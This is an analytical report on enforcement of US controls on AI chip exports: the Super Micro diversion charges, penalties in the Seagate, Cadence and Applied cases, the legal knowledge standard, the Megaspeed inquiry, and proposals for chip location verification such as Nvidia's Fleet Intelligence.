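Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian manufacturer of servers that contain Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker who worked with them as a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

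The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how three people allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use and then send them to China. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the value of the smuggled goods, but prosecutors tie a smaller amount, at least $510 million, to diversion during a few weeks from late April 2025. The defendants allegedly used false documents to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, and thousands of dummy servers to deceive government inspectors and the company's auditors.

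Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the charges against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). In March 2026 the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive.

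In a letter from Supermicro (2026), Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company appeared to be a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team. In August Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior executive until March. The investigation also found no direct sales to known restricted parties, but the indictment alleges sales through another company. Super Micro dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy.

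An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of circumvention or diversion. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then, which would mean the investigation missed it.

The government is now looking beyond the three defendants. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury has demanded documents about the company's compliance programme and internal controls, and that the company has also had subpoenas or inquiries from the SEC, BIS and foreign authorities. In Taiwan, investigators detained four employees for questioning in July. In mid-November, *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Manhattan investigators were also asking how Super Micro's hardware had reached China. The company said that Megaspeed, the firm at the centre of that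 inquiry, was never its customer. Two days later, it was still unclear whether prosecutors would charge Super Micro itself, according to *Super Micro Falls 5% as Reported DOJ Smuggling Probe Weighs* (Moadel, 2026).

The Cadence case suggests that a company isn't cleared just because its employees deceived the compliance department. Cadence's employees also hid the customer from compliance staff, and Cadence still accepted criminal responsibility. But it admitted much broader knowledge than anyone has shown at Super Micro, including that it knew its past exports had been unlawful by the time it let the contracts pass to Phytium.

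### Penalties compared with sales

| Case | Status | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Settled in 2023 and admitted the conduct | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence | Agreed in 2025 to plead guilty, and settled a civil case | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 310% |
| Applied Materials | Settled in 2026 and admitted the conduct | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
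| Super Micro | Prosecutors charged three people, one of whom has pleaded guilty; the company faces no charge | About $2.5 billion in purchases, not all of it identified as diverted | None so far | None so far |

Of the three cases, Seagate's had by far the largest unlawful sales and the smallest fine as a share of them. Three cases are too few to make that a pattern, but the fine would do little to deter a company that expected the same treatment. If that company earned Alder's 60% margin, it would keep more than half its profit after paying 27% of its sales, even if it were certain to be caught.

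The maximum penalty may also be too small to deter a sale that protects a larger account. Applied stood to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC moved all its business elsewhere. At a 25% margin, one year of that business would earn about as much as the company paid in 2026. A board that believed refusing to sell the implanters would lose it the whole account had much more at stake than the $126 million invoiced, and a fine based on the invoices does not reflect that larger amount.

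The Seagate and Applied settlements also included a heavier punishment, the denial of export privileges, but BIS suspended it on condition that the companies paid and completed their audits. Both kept exporting. This fits the suspicion that a government will hesitate to shut down a supplier its own economy needs, though it can still threaten the company with the suspended order for several years.

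Prison is a threat mainly in the Super Micro case, where Liaw faces up to 20 years. The Justice Department charged Cadence as a company, and its announcement named no individual defendants. Applied's compliance group had advised executives that the route was lawful, which would have made wilfulness hard to prove. Mistaken compliance advice can therefore lead a company into a breach and also protect its managers from prison.

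### What the cases have in common and what they leave out

Better screening of buyers would not have prevented the breaches at Seagate, Applied and Cadence. Seagate and Applied dealt openly with the restricted customer, and enough people at Cadence knew who its customer was. Compliance staff were present in at least three of the four cases and stopped none of them in time. At Cadence, sales staff withheld information from them; at Super Micro, the defendants allegedly deceived them; and at Applied, they supplied the mistaken legal theory themselves. Applied had sought more than 1,100 licences, so its compliance programme would have impressed an outsider who judged it by size.

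The official accounts describe pressure from customers, competitors and sales targets, but they don't mention any threat of punishment by Beijing. Chinese officials may have applied pressure that the documents omit, but on the known facts the profit from selling, m·V, is enough to explain the breaches. Companies that now face Decree 835 have the same commercial motives and a new reason to give in to them.

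All of these companies are American, and US investigators can reach their records and managers. A foreign distributor with a handful of staff is harder to pursue, although prosecutors do bring some cases against small firms in the United States. For example, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

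Open breaches are also easier to detect than secret ones, so published cases can overstate how often companies break a rule because they misread it. Suppose five companies break a rule openly after misreading it, and five break it deliberately and in secret. If investigators catch four of the first group and one of the second, misreadings will account for four of the five published cases but only half of the breaches. Seagate announced its sales publicly, but a company that made similar sales quietly, through a subsidiary with a different name, might never appear in the record.

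Sales that companies refuse are nearly as hard to see. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people over attempts to buy AI servers in the name of companies in Thailand. Two of the purchases, in October 2023 and April 2024, fell through. They are public only because of the charges, and most orders that careful sellers turn away never become public. The cases therefore can't show what proportion of companies obey.

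The allegations against the Super Micro defendants suggest that outside estimates of the hidden trade could be low. The defendants allegedly shipped $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks, while *5G CATS* repeats an estimate of about twice that for all restricted destinations over three months. The comparison is rough because the periods barely overlap and one figure counts whole servers while the other counts Nvidia's chips.

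Official cases also come late. BIS penalised Applied more than five years after the first breach and three and a half years after the last, and Cadence's plea agreement came a decade after its first unlawful sale. If its case took as long as Applied's, a company that broke the AI chip controls in their first months might not face a public penalty until 2027 or 2028.

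## Selling through intermediaries without establishing the end user

Seagate and Applied Materials knew they were supplying Huawei and SMIC. A company that sells through distributors, server makers or cloud firms may not know who will use its chips, and it can deliberately avoid finding out. Whether it has broken the law often depends on the knowledge standard.

### What the law counts as knowing

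BIS can fine a company for some breaches regardless of what it knew, as in FedEx's case. Other duties apply only when the seller knows certain facts. According to BIS guidance, which Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), these include who will use the goods, for what, and where they will end up. If Alder sells 1,000 chips to a data centre in a third country and the owner later resells them to Country B, Alder's liability will usually depend on what it knew when it shipped them.

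Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. A seller who thinks the buyer is very probably a front, and ships without asking, legally knows that the buyer is a front.

A seller's duties depend largely on "red flags", warning signs that require it to ask questions. BIS's examples include a buyer who won't say what the product is for, a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, and a freight company named as the final destination. If there are no red flags, BIS guidance generally lets a seller rely on what the customer tells it. A seller who goes ahead despite a red flag that "cannot be explained or justified" risks being treated as if it had known the truth. Deliberately ignoring red flags can also increase the penalty.

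The suspended affiliates rule covered companies at least half owned by listed ones, so sellers would also have had to find out who owned their buyers. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) also applies to the rule's changes to the part of the regulations containing the red-flag guidance.

### Why a seller may gain from not asking

Suppose the data centre that ordered Alder's 1,000 chips has enough electricity for only 200. Alder is honestly ignorant if it asks about the shortfall and ships after receiving convincing documents for a planned extension, which the buyer turns out to have forged. It is careless if it processes the order without anyone comparing the two numbers. It is deliberately avoiding knowledge if a salesperson notices the mismatch and her manager tells her to leave it out of the file.

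The compliance inequality can be adapted to these cases. In this example, Alder's profit is still $12 million and the maximum penalty is still $40 million. The user really is a Country B company, and officials have a 40% chance of tracing the chips to it. If they do, they must then prove that Alder knew, in the broad legal sense. The table's probabilities of proving this are invented.

| Alder's conduct | What officials find in its files | Chance of proving knowledge | Expected penalty |
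|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ignorance | Sensible questions and forged answers | 5% | $0.8 million |
| Carelessness | An odd order that nobody queried | 50% | $8 million |
| Deliberate avoidance, nothing in writing | An odd order that nobody queried | 50% | $8 million |
| Deliberate avoidance, with an email | The manager's instruction | 95% | $15.2 million |

If Alder had asked and learned the truth, it would have lost the $12 million. Not asking is therefore more profitable unless the chance of proof is above 75%, and in the table only the email raises it that far. A company that deliberately avoids asking leaves the same records as one that is merely careless, so officials who punish both equally will be too hard on the careless company or too soft on the deliberate one.

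Before the sale, Alder doesn't know whether this buyer is a front. If one in ten such buyers is a front and a proper check costs $50,000, Alder spends $500,000 on checks for each front it finds, and checking pays only if the chance of proof exceeds 78%. If only one in 100 is a front, the checks cost $5 million for each one found, and checking doesn't pay even if proof is certain. The distributor in an earlier section found it worthwhile to check a $10 million buyer because it had a 10% margin and assumed that BIS could fine it regardless of what it knew. Checking is less worthwhile for Alder because its margin is high and its knowledge has to be proved.

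The calculation leaves out the loss of export privileges and the threat of prison. The possible loss of export privileges gives a company a strong reason to ask who the end user is. The threat of prison may mainly lead managers to keep things out of writing.

Checks also benefit Alder when they uncover nothing, because they leave a record of sensible questions, which moves Alder towards the first row of the table. A company that cares only about money would therefore want a check thorough enough to impress an investigator but unlikely to lose it the sale. This dilution is hard to see from outside because the company did ask questions.

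### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was long one of Nvidia's bigger customers. US investigators suspect that it passed Nvidia chips to China. The public evidence of how much it bought comes from the press. Warren's letter cites an October 2025 New York Times article headlined "A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales" and a December 2025 Bloomberg article that called the company Nvidia's biggest partner in Southeast Asia.

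According to Bot Mutiny's news blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. No charges were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a chronology that marks which events are only alleged.

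The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The statement is dated 16 November 2026, though some reports date it a day later. Singapore's police and customs began a separate investigation in February 2025. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

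In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The two departments confirmed all these events but did not disclose what the inspectors found.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that Nvidia says it chose to stop selling. The dates suggest that the request for records prompted that choice, though Nvidia may have had other reasons. If the request did prompt it, a government inquiry led Nvidia to stop the sales within weeks, which its own screening had not done.

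Accounts of the period from August 2025 to the end of the year come mostly from unnamed sources. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. According to the summary in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents reportedly refused to meet Teter and showed Kessler the emails. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to follow normal procedure strictly.

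It isn't unusual for agents to talk to a company's representatives during a case, the Times noted. But these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their superior's name, and some officials thought the contact might taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. People familiar with the matter told the Times that officials moved the case to avoid any risk of compromising the investigation, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

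Officially, the departments said only that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection. They gave no reason and did not mention the email.

The pause came after the email, but this doesn't show that the email caused it. Commerce agents can't prosecute anyone, so a case that looked criminal would have needed the Justice Department anyway. Even the Times's sources describe officials protecting the case rather than Nvidia getting it stopped. The Justice Department's request, with its date and reasons, would be better evidence than the order of events, but it isn't public.

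Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Its home ministry made the complaint public on 12 November 2026. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in Washington on 12 and 13 November, and the two governments agreed to keep discussing the Megaspeed case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

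The American account of a joint inspection in June doesn't contradict this complaint, since the two governments could have worked together then and disagreed over evidence later. US prosecutors may have wanted to withhold their evidence once the case became criminal, but they have not given a reason.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were looking for breaches of Singapore law, such as lying about who would use the servers. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that the police had found no offence but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. Investigations were continuing. On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore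 working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and the Federal Register scheduled it for publication on 25 November. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and sets a presumption of denial for licence applications.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any had taken place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to press reports. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use all legal means to protect its reputation.

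American officials disagree about why the listing took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen". The news site Axios reported that he had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay at the White House, which the Commerce Department denies. The risk of alerting a suspect, sometimes a good reason to delay a listing, is a weak one here because US agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025.

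Nvidia put Megaspeed on its private list 17 months before the government added the company to the public Entity List. During that time, a server maker or parts supplier that checked the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed, and Nvidia had no general duty to warn other sellers. Nvidia, the country's largest chip designer, had stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the government acted. A public list works as a control only if the government adds suspicious buyers promptly.

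Even a complete inspection would have settled only part of the matter. Inspectors can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre and establish whether any are missing, but they can't tell from the count whether Chinese companies are renting those chips from abroad, which US rules largely allowed until BIS extended them in November 2026. Suspicions about Southeast Asian data centres concern both remote rental and the removal of chips, but only removal is diversion.

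### What Nvidia said about diversion

Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Bloomberg reports of 17 May and 20 November cited in Warren's letter. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. By 20 November, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for five months. That same day, the Justice Department announced arrests over Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

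Saying there is "no evidence" is a stronger claim than saying nothing has been proven, and a request from federal investigators is at least a reason to avoid making it. In defence of these remarks, a company can stop selling to a customer because the government is asking about it, without having evidence that the customer did anything wrong, and an arrest is only an accusation. In June 2026, Warren asked Nvidia's audit committee which records supported the "no evidence" claim and whether the board had commissioned an independent evaluation of export compliance.

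Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive on 23 November, the day BIS filed the Megaspeed listing. On 3 December he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex, and that stopping it requires industry and government to work together. In saying this, he accepted that smuggling happens, which he had not done in his 2025 remarks.

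He did not accept that Nvidia was at fault, saying he believed it "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would do so. He also said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and attributed the new questions about the company to recent media reports.

These statements are about belief, but the legal test is wider. A seller that never believed a customer was diverting chips may still have known it in the legal sense if it was aware of a high probability of diversion and avoided finding out. Huang's denial could therefore be true without settling whether Nvidia complied. He also spoke only about his own belief, while other people at Nvidia presumably reviewed Megaspeed's orders. Their files, especially those from before June 2025, matter more than what he believed.

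The reference to recent reports is the weakest part of the testimony. The New York Times article on Megaspeed had appeared fourteen months earlier, and Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it four months before that. If nobody at Nvidia suspected Megaspeed in June 2025, the company still has to explain why it put Megaspeed on the list. Caution after a government request would be a good explanation, but it would also mean that Nvidia had reason to doubt the customer when Huang said there was no evidence.

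Huang also had a possible conflict of interest. He has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, but told the committee that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information. Neither the relationship nor his denial shows how Nvidia handled Megaspeed's orders. But compliance staff may hesitate to question a customer with a personal connection to the chief executive, so a company in that position needs someone else to decide.

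Warren went further at the hearing and accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. To prove that, investigators would have to show what he knew when he spoke. Huang testified that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and has deployed software to help detect smuggling. These changes would make it harder to plead ignorance if another customer like Megaspeed appeared, because senior staff would be responsible for noticing.

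### TSMC and the chip inside Huawei's processor

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a similar problem at the other end of the supply chain. It stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched one that TSMC had been producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

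TSMC was better able than Nvidia to find out who the end user was. Nvidia sells a standard product, and nothing about the chip indicates who will use it. A foundry makes each chip to the customer's own design, so it can ask why a company of that size and history needs that processor. TSMC had also made AI processors for Huawei before the 2020 rule, so it had earlier designs to compare with Sophgo's. Comparing them might have exposed the connection to Huawei, depending on how similar the designs were and whether TSMC could lawfully use one customer's files to check another's.

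The discovery was also easier to act on because the chip in Huawei's processor could be traced to one factory and one order, while a standard Nvidia chip found in China may have passed through several lawful sales first. An outside laboratory could therefore expose in one examination what the buyer had hidden from the manufacturer.

In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore, according to the notice on govinfo. Only eight of the 16 have "Sophgo" or "Sophon" in their names, so a seller that searched its orders for those two words would have missed the other eight, such as Jiangsu Suanxin Technology.

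BIS made a more important change the same month, when it imposed on foundries the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry that asks nothing can't ship such a chip without a licence, even if officials could never prove what it knew. In Alder's terms, the chance of proving knowledge no longer affects the foundry's decision, and checking helps it make the sale, whereas under the knowledge standard a check could lose the sale.

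A similar presumption would be harder to apply to Nvidia. Only a few companies make advanced chips to order, and their customers are large enough for BIS to approve one by one. Finished AI chips go to thousands of buyers, many through resellers, so a presumption against all of them would block a lot of legitimate trade or overwhelm BIS with applications. The presumption could be limited to large orders from new cloud companies in a few countries, which would have covered a customer like Megaspeed when it was new.

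### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, and the available figures measure different things. Criminal cases give a minimum. Warren's letter gives values for two: $510 million in servers in the Super Micro case, and $160 million in H100 and H200 chips that another network allegedly exported or tried to export. The two total $670 million, but some of those goods never arrived. The Commerce and Justice departments say that prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations over "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, but that total includes chips the defendants allegedly only planned to smuggle, and the departments did not break it down.

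The Financial Times published a higher estimate in July 2025 of $1 billion worth of chips in three months, which *5G CATS* repeats. At that rate, $4 billion worth would cross in a year. If buyers paid between $25,000 and $50,000 a chip, the three-month figure represents between 20,000 and 40,000 chips. The estimate depends on the deals that reporters can find, so it misses hidden ones and may include some that sellers invented or never delivered.

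The highest figure comes from the short-seller Culper Research. Warren's letter quotes its claim that more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing chips in the fiscal year to January 2026 was still "driven by China". That revenue was well over $100 billion, so the claim implies more than $20 billion, at least five times the annual rate from the Financial Times figure. Culper's measure is wider, though, because it counts sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as illegal diversion. Chips that stay in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers are not diverted. Culper's claim also calls for caution because short-sellers make money when a company's shares fall.

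A range from under $1 billion to more than $20 billion is too wide to establish whether the controls are working. Random inspections would narrow it. If BIS visited 100 buyers chosen at random and found chips missing at five, it could say with reasonable confidence that between about 2% and 11% of all such buyers had lost or moved some. Inspecting only suspicious buyers catches more offenders per visit, but it doesn't allow that kind of estimate. If BIS visited 100 companies like Megaspeed and found chips missing at 50, it would still know almost nothing about the rest of the market.

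## Building location checks into chips

Inspectors can visit only a small share of the data centres that buy AI chips. Chips that could prove their location would let BIS check far more of them, and some US lawmakers have been trying to require this feature since 2025. Chinese officials suspect it would also let Americans spy on Chinese computers or switch them off. Throughout 2025, Nvidia told both governments that its chips had no such feature. In November 2026, it announced that some foreign customers would have to run software that reports where their chips are.

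### Tracking, shutdown and back doors

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its seller or licence says it is. Remote shutdown, often called a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner turn the chip off from a distance. A back door is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

A chip can support location checks without allowing remote shutdown, because a check only requires the chip to answer a message, not to accept and carry out an order. A check also isn't a back door if the owner knows about it and can read the code that performs it, because it isn't hidden.

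Designers can still combine these features, for example by preventing a chip from starting until it passes a location check. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, initially considered a similar approach. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill with rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from booting up.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other lawmakers from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, was narrower. It would make companies such as Nvidia add location verification to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoided a mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". The draft also put off more intrusive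 measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. A suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that Congress had only postponed remote shutdown.

### What a timed signal can prove

The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time.

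No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

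Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. An answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, although timing the chip from several servers narrows the area. Places close to China need a much stricter time limit. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a server there would have to get its answer in under a millisecond.

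A slow answer proves little about where a chip is. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 30 milliseconds to respond, but so could a chip anywhere within 4,500 km, including most of China. The check can therefore confirm that an honest buyer's chip is where it should be, but proving that a chip has been moved takes a physical inspection.

Cheating is difficult but possible. If an operator in Singapore forwarded a location-check message to a chip in China, the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. To avoid this delay, the operator would need a copy of the chip's secret key on a computer in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

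Estimates of the method's accuracy vary. Tim Fist, a former engineer, expects it to identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to a third-hand report in Voltgrid News. Light travels 32 km and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so this accuracy requires a nearby server and almost no other delay. Even then, the check can't distinguish neighbouring data centres or reveal who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia will pass even if a Chinese company rents them.

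The technical evidence so far shows that companies can run such checks, but not that the checks can catch someone trying to cheat. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, whereas an export control has to work even when the person running the data centre may be the smuggler.

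### Beijing's summons and Nvidia's answer

China reacted to the Chip Security Act before the bill had made any progress in Congress. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built back doors into their chips. That week, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that officials explore location checks. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip.

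Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' call for tracking features and unnamed US experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". The regulator identified no specific flaw in the H20.

A location check on an H20 in China would have been of little use to Washington, since US rules allowed the chip to be there. Remote shutdown would have been a real danger to Chinese buyers, but the bill didn't require it, so the regulator was objecting to something Congress might demand later.

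The summons was not a penalty, and the fine for failing to fix a security flaw is at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Losing the Chinese market was a much bigger threat to Nvidia. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and ruled seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them. Geopolitechs thought a similar review of Nvidia was likely if Washington kept pushing location checks and Nvidia couldn't satisfy the regulator.

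Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had back doors, and published a longer statement in August. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the company said its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too. It pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US government designed so that officials could decipher calls. It also rejected a comparison with phone-finding features, saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

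This is a good argument against hidden features and remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against a location check that the buyer knows about, which is what the bill required. Still, Nvidia's distinction described the kind of product it could offer Washington without contradicting what it had told Beijing.

### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring the temperature, power use and faults of a customer's chips. Customers installed it themselves, and it could read data from a chip but not change its settings. Nvidia repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The company told Wccftech that the software could show which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware pointed out that smugglers would not opt in.

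Meanwhile, the industry was telling Congress that mandatory checks were not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment. It was already offering its own software by then, which supports Foster's account, but a service for willing customers is much easier to build than one that must resist tampering by unwilling ones.

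The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Commerce Department could choose the type, such as on-site audits, statements by companies or signals timed to estimate a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the revised bill's deadlines with those in the original.

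| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce requires reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is in a permitted place | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

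If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger one in December 2030. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because operators who know when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day.

Lawmakers have since moved to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban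 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December the Act was still not law, and Congress was expected to release the text of the defence bill within days.

Nvidia acted before Congress did. By 6 November it was reportedly requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States.

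### Why Nvidia changed its position

Nvidia says it is trying to combat smuggling. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he had focused on technology and had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently".

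Pressure from Washington explains the timing better. Nvidia made its announcement three days before the hearing, while investigators were examining its sales and Congress was close to passing a tracking requirement. A company that already has a working tool is in a good position to persuade officials to accept it instead of something stricter.

Beijing also had less to threaten by November 2026, because Nvidia had stopped shipping data-centre products to China. In the summer of 2025, Tang reported, Nvidia had hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there, so expected retaliation was high. The new requirement applies to all foreign neoclouds, so if sales to China resume, Nvidia will have to decide whether Chinese neoclouds must install the software too.

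Some customers had reasons to adopt Nvidia's tool. BIS had just imposed new licence requirements on some advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that honest customers who had already passed background checks would face another compliance requirement.

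### How much Fleet Intelligence can control

On each server, the data-centre operator installs a small program that sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the code so that customers can inspect it. On newer chips the service also performs attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own configuration and Nvidia checks it against the expected values, daily or on demand.

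Attestation would make some frauds harder. Dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme can fool someone counting boxes, but they can't produce a valid signature. However, Nvidia said in May 2026 that attestation works only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, the models in one of the alleged smuggling cases.

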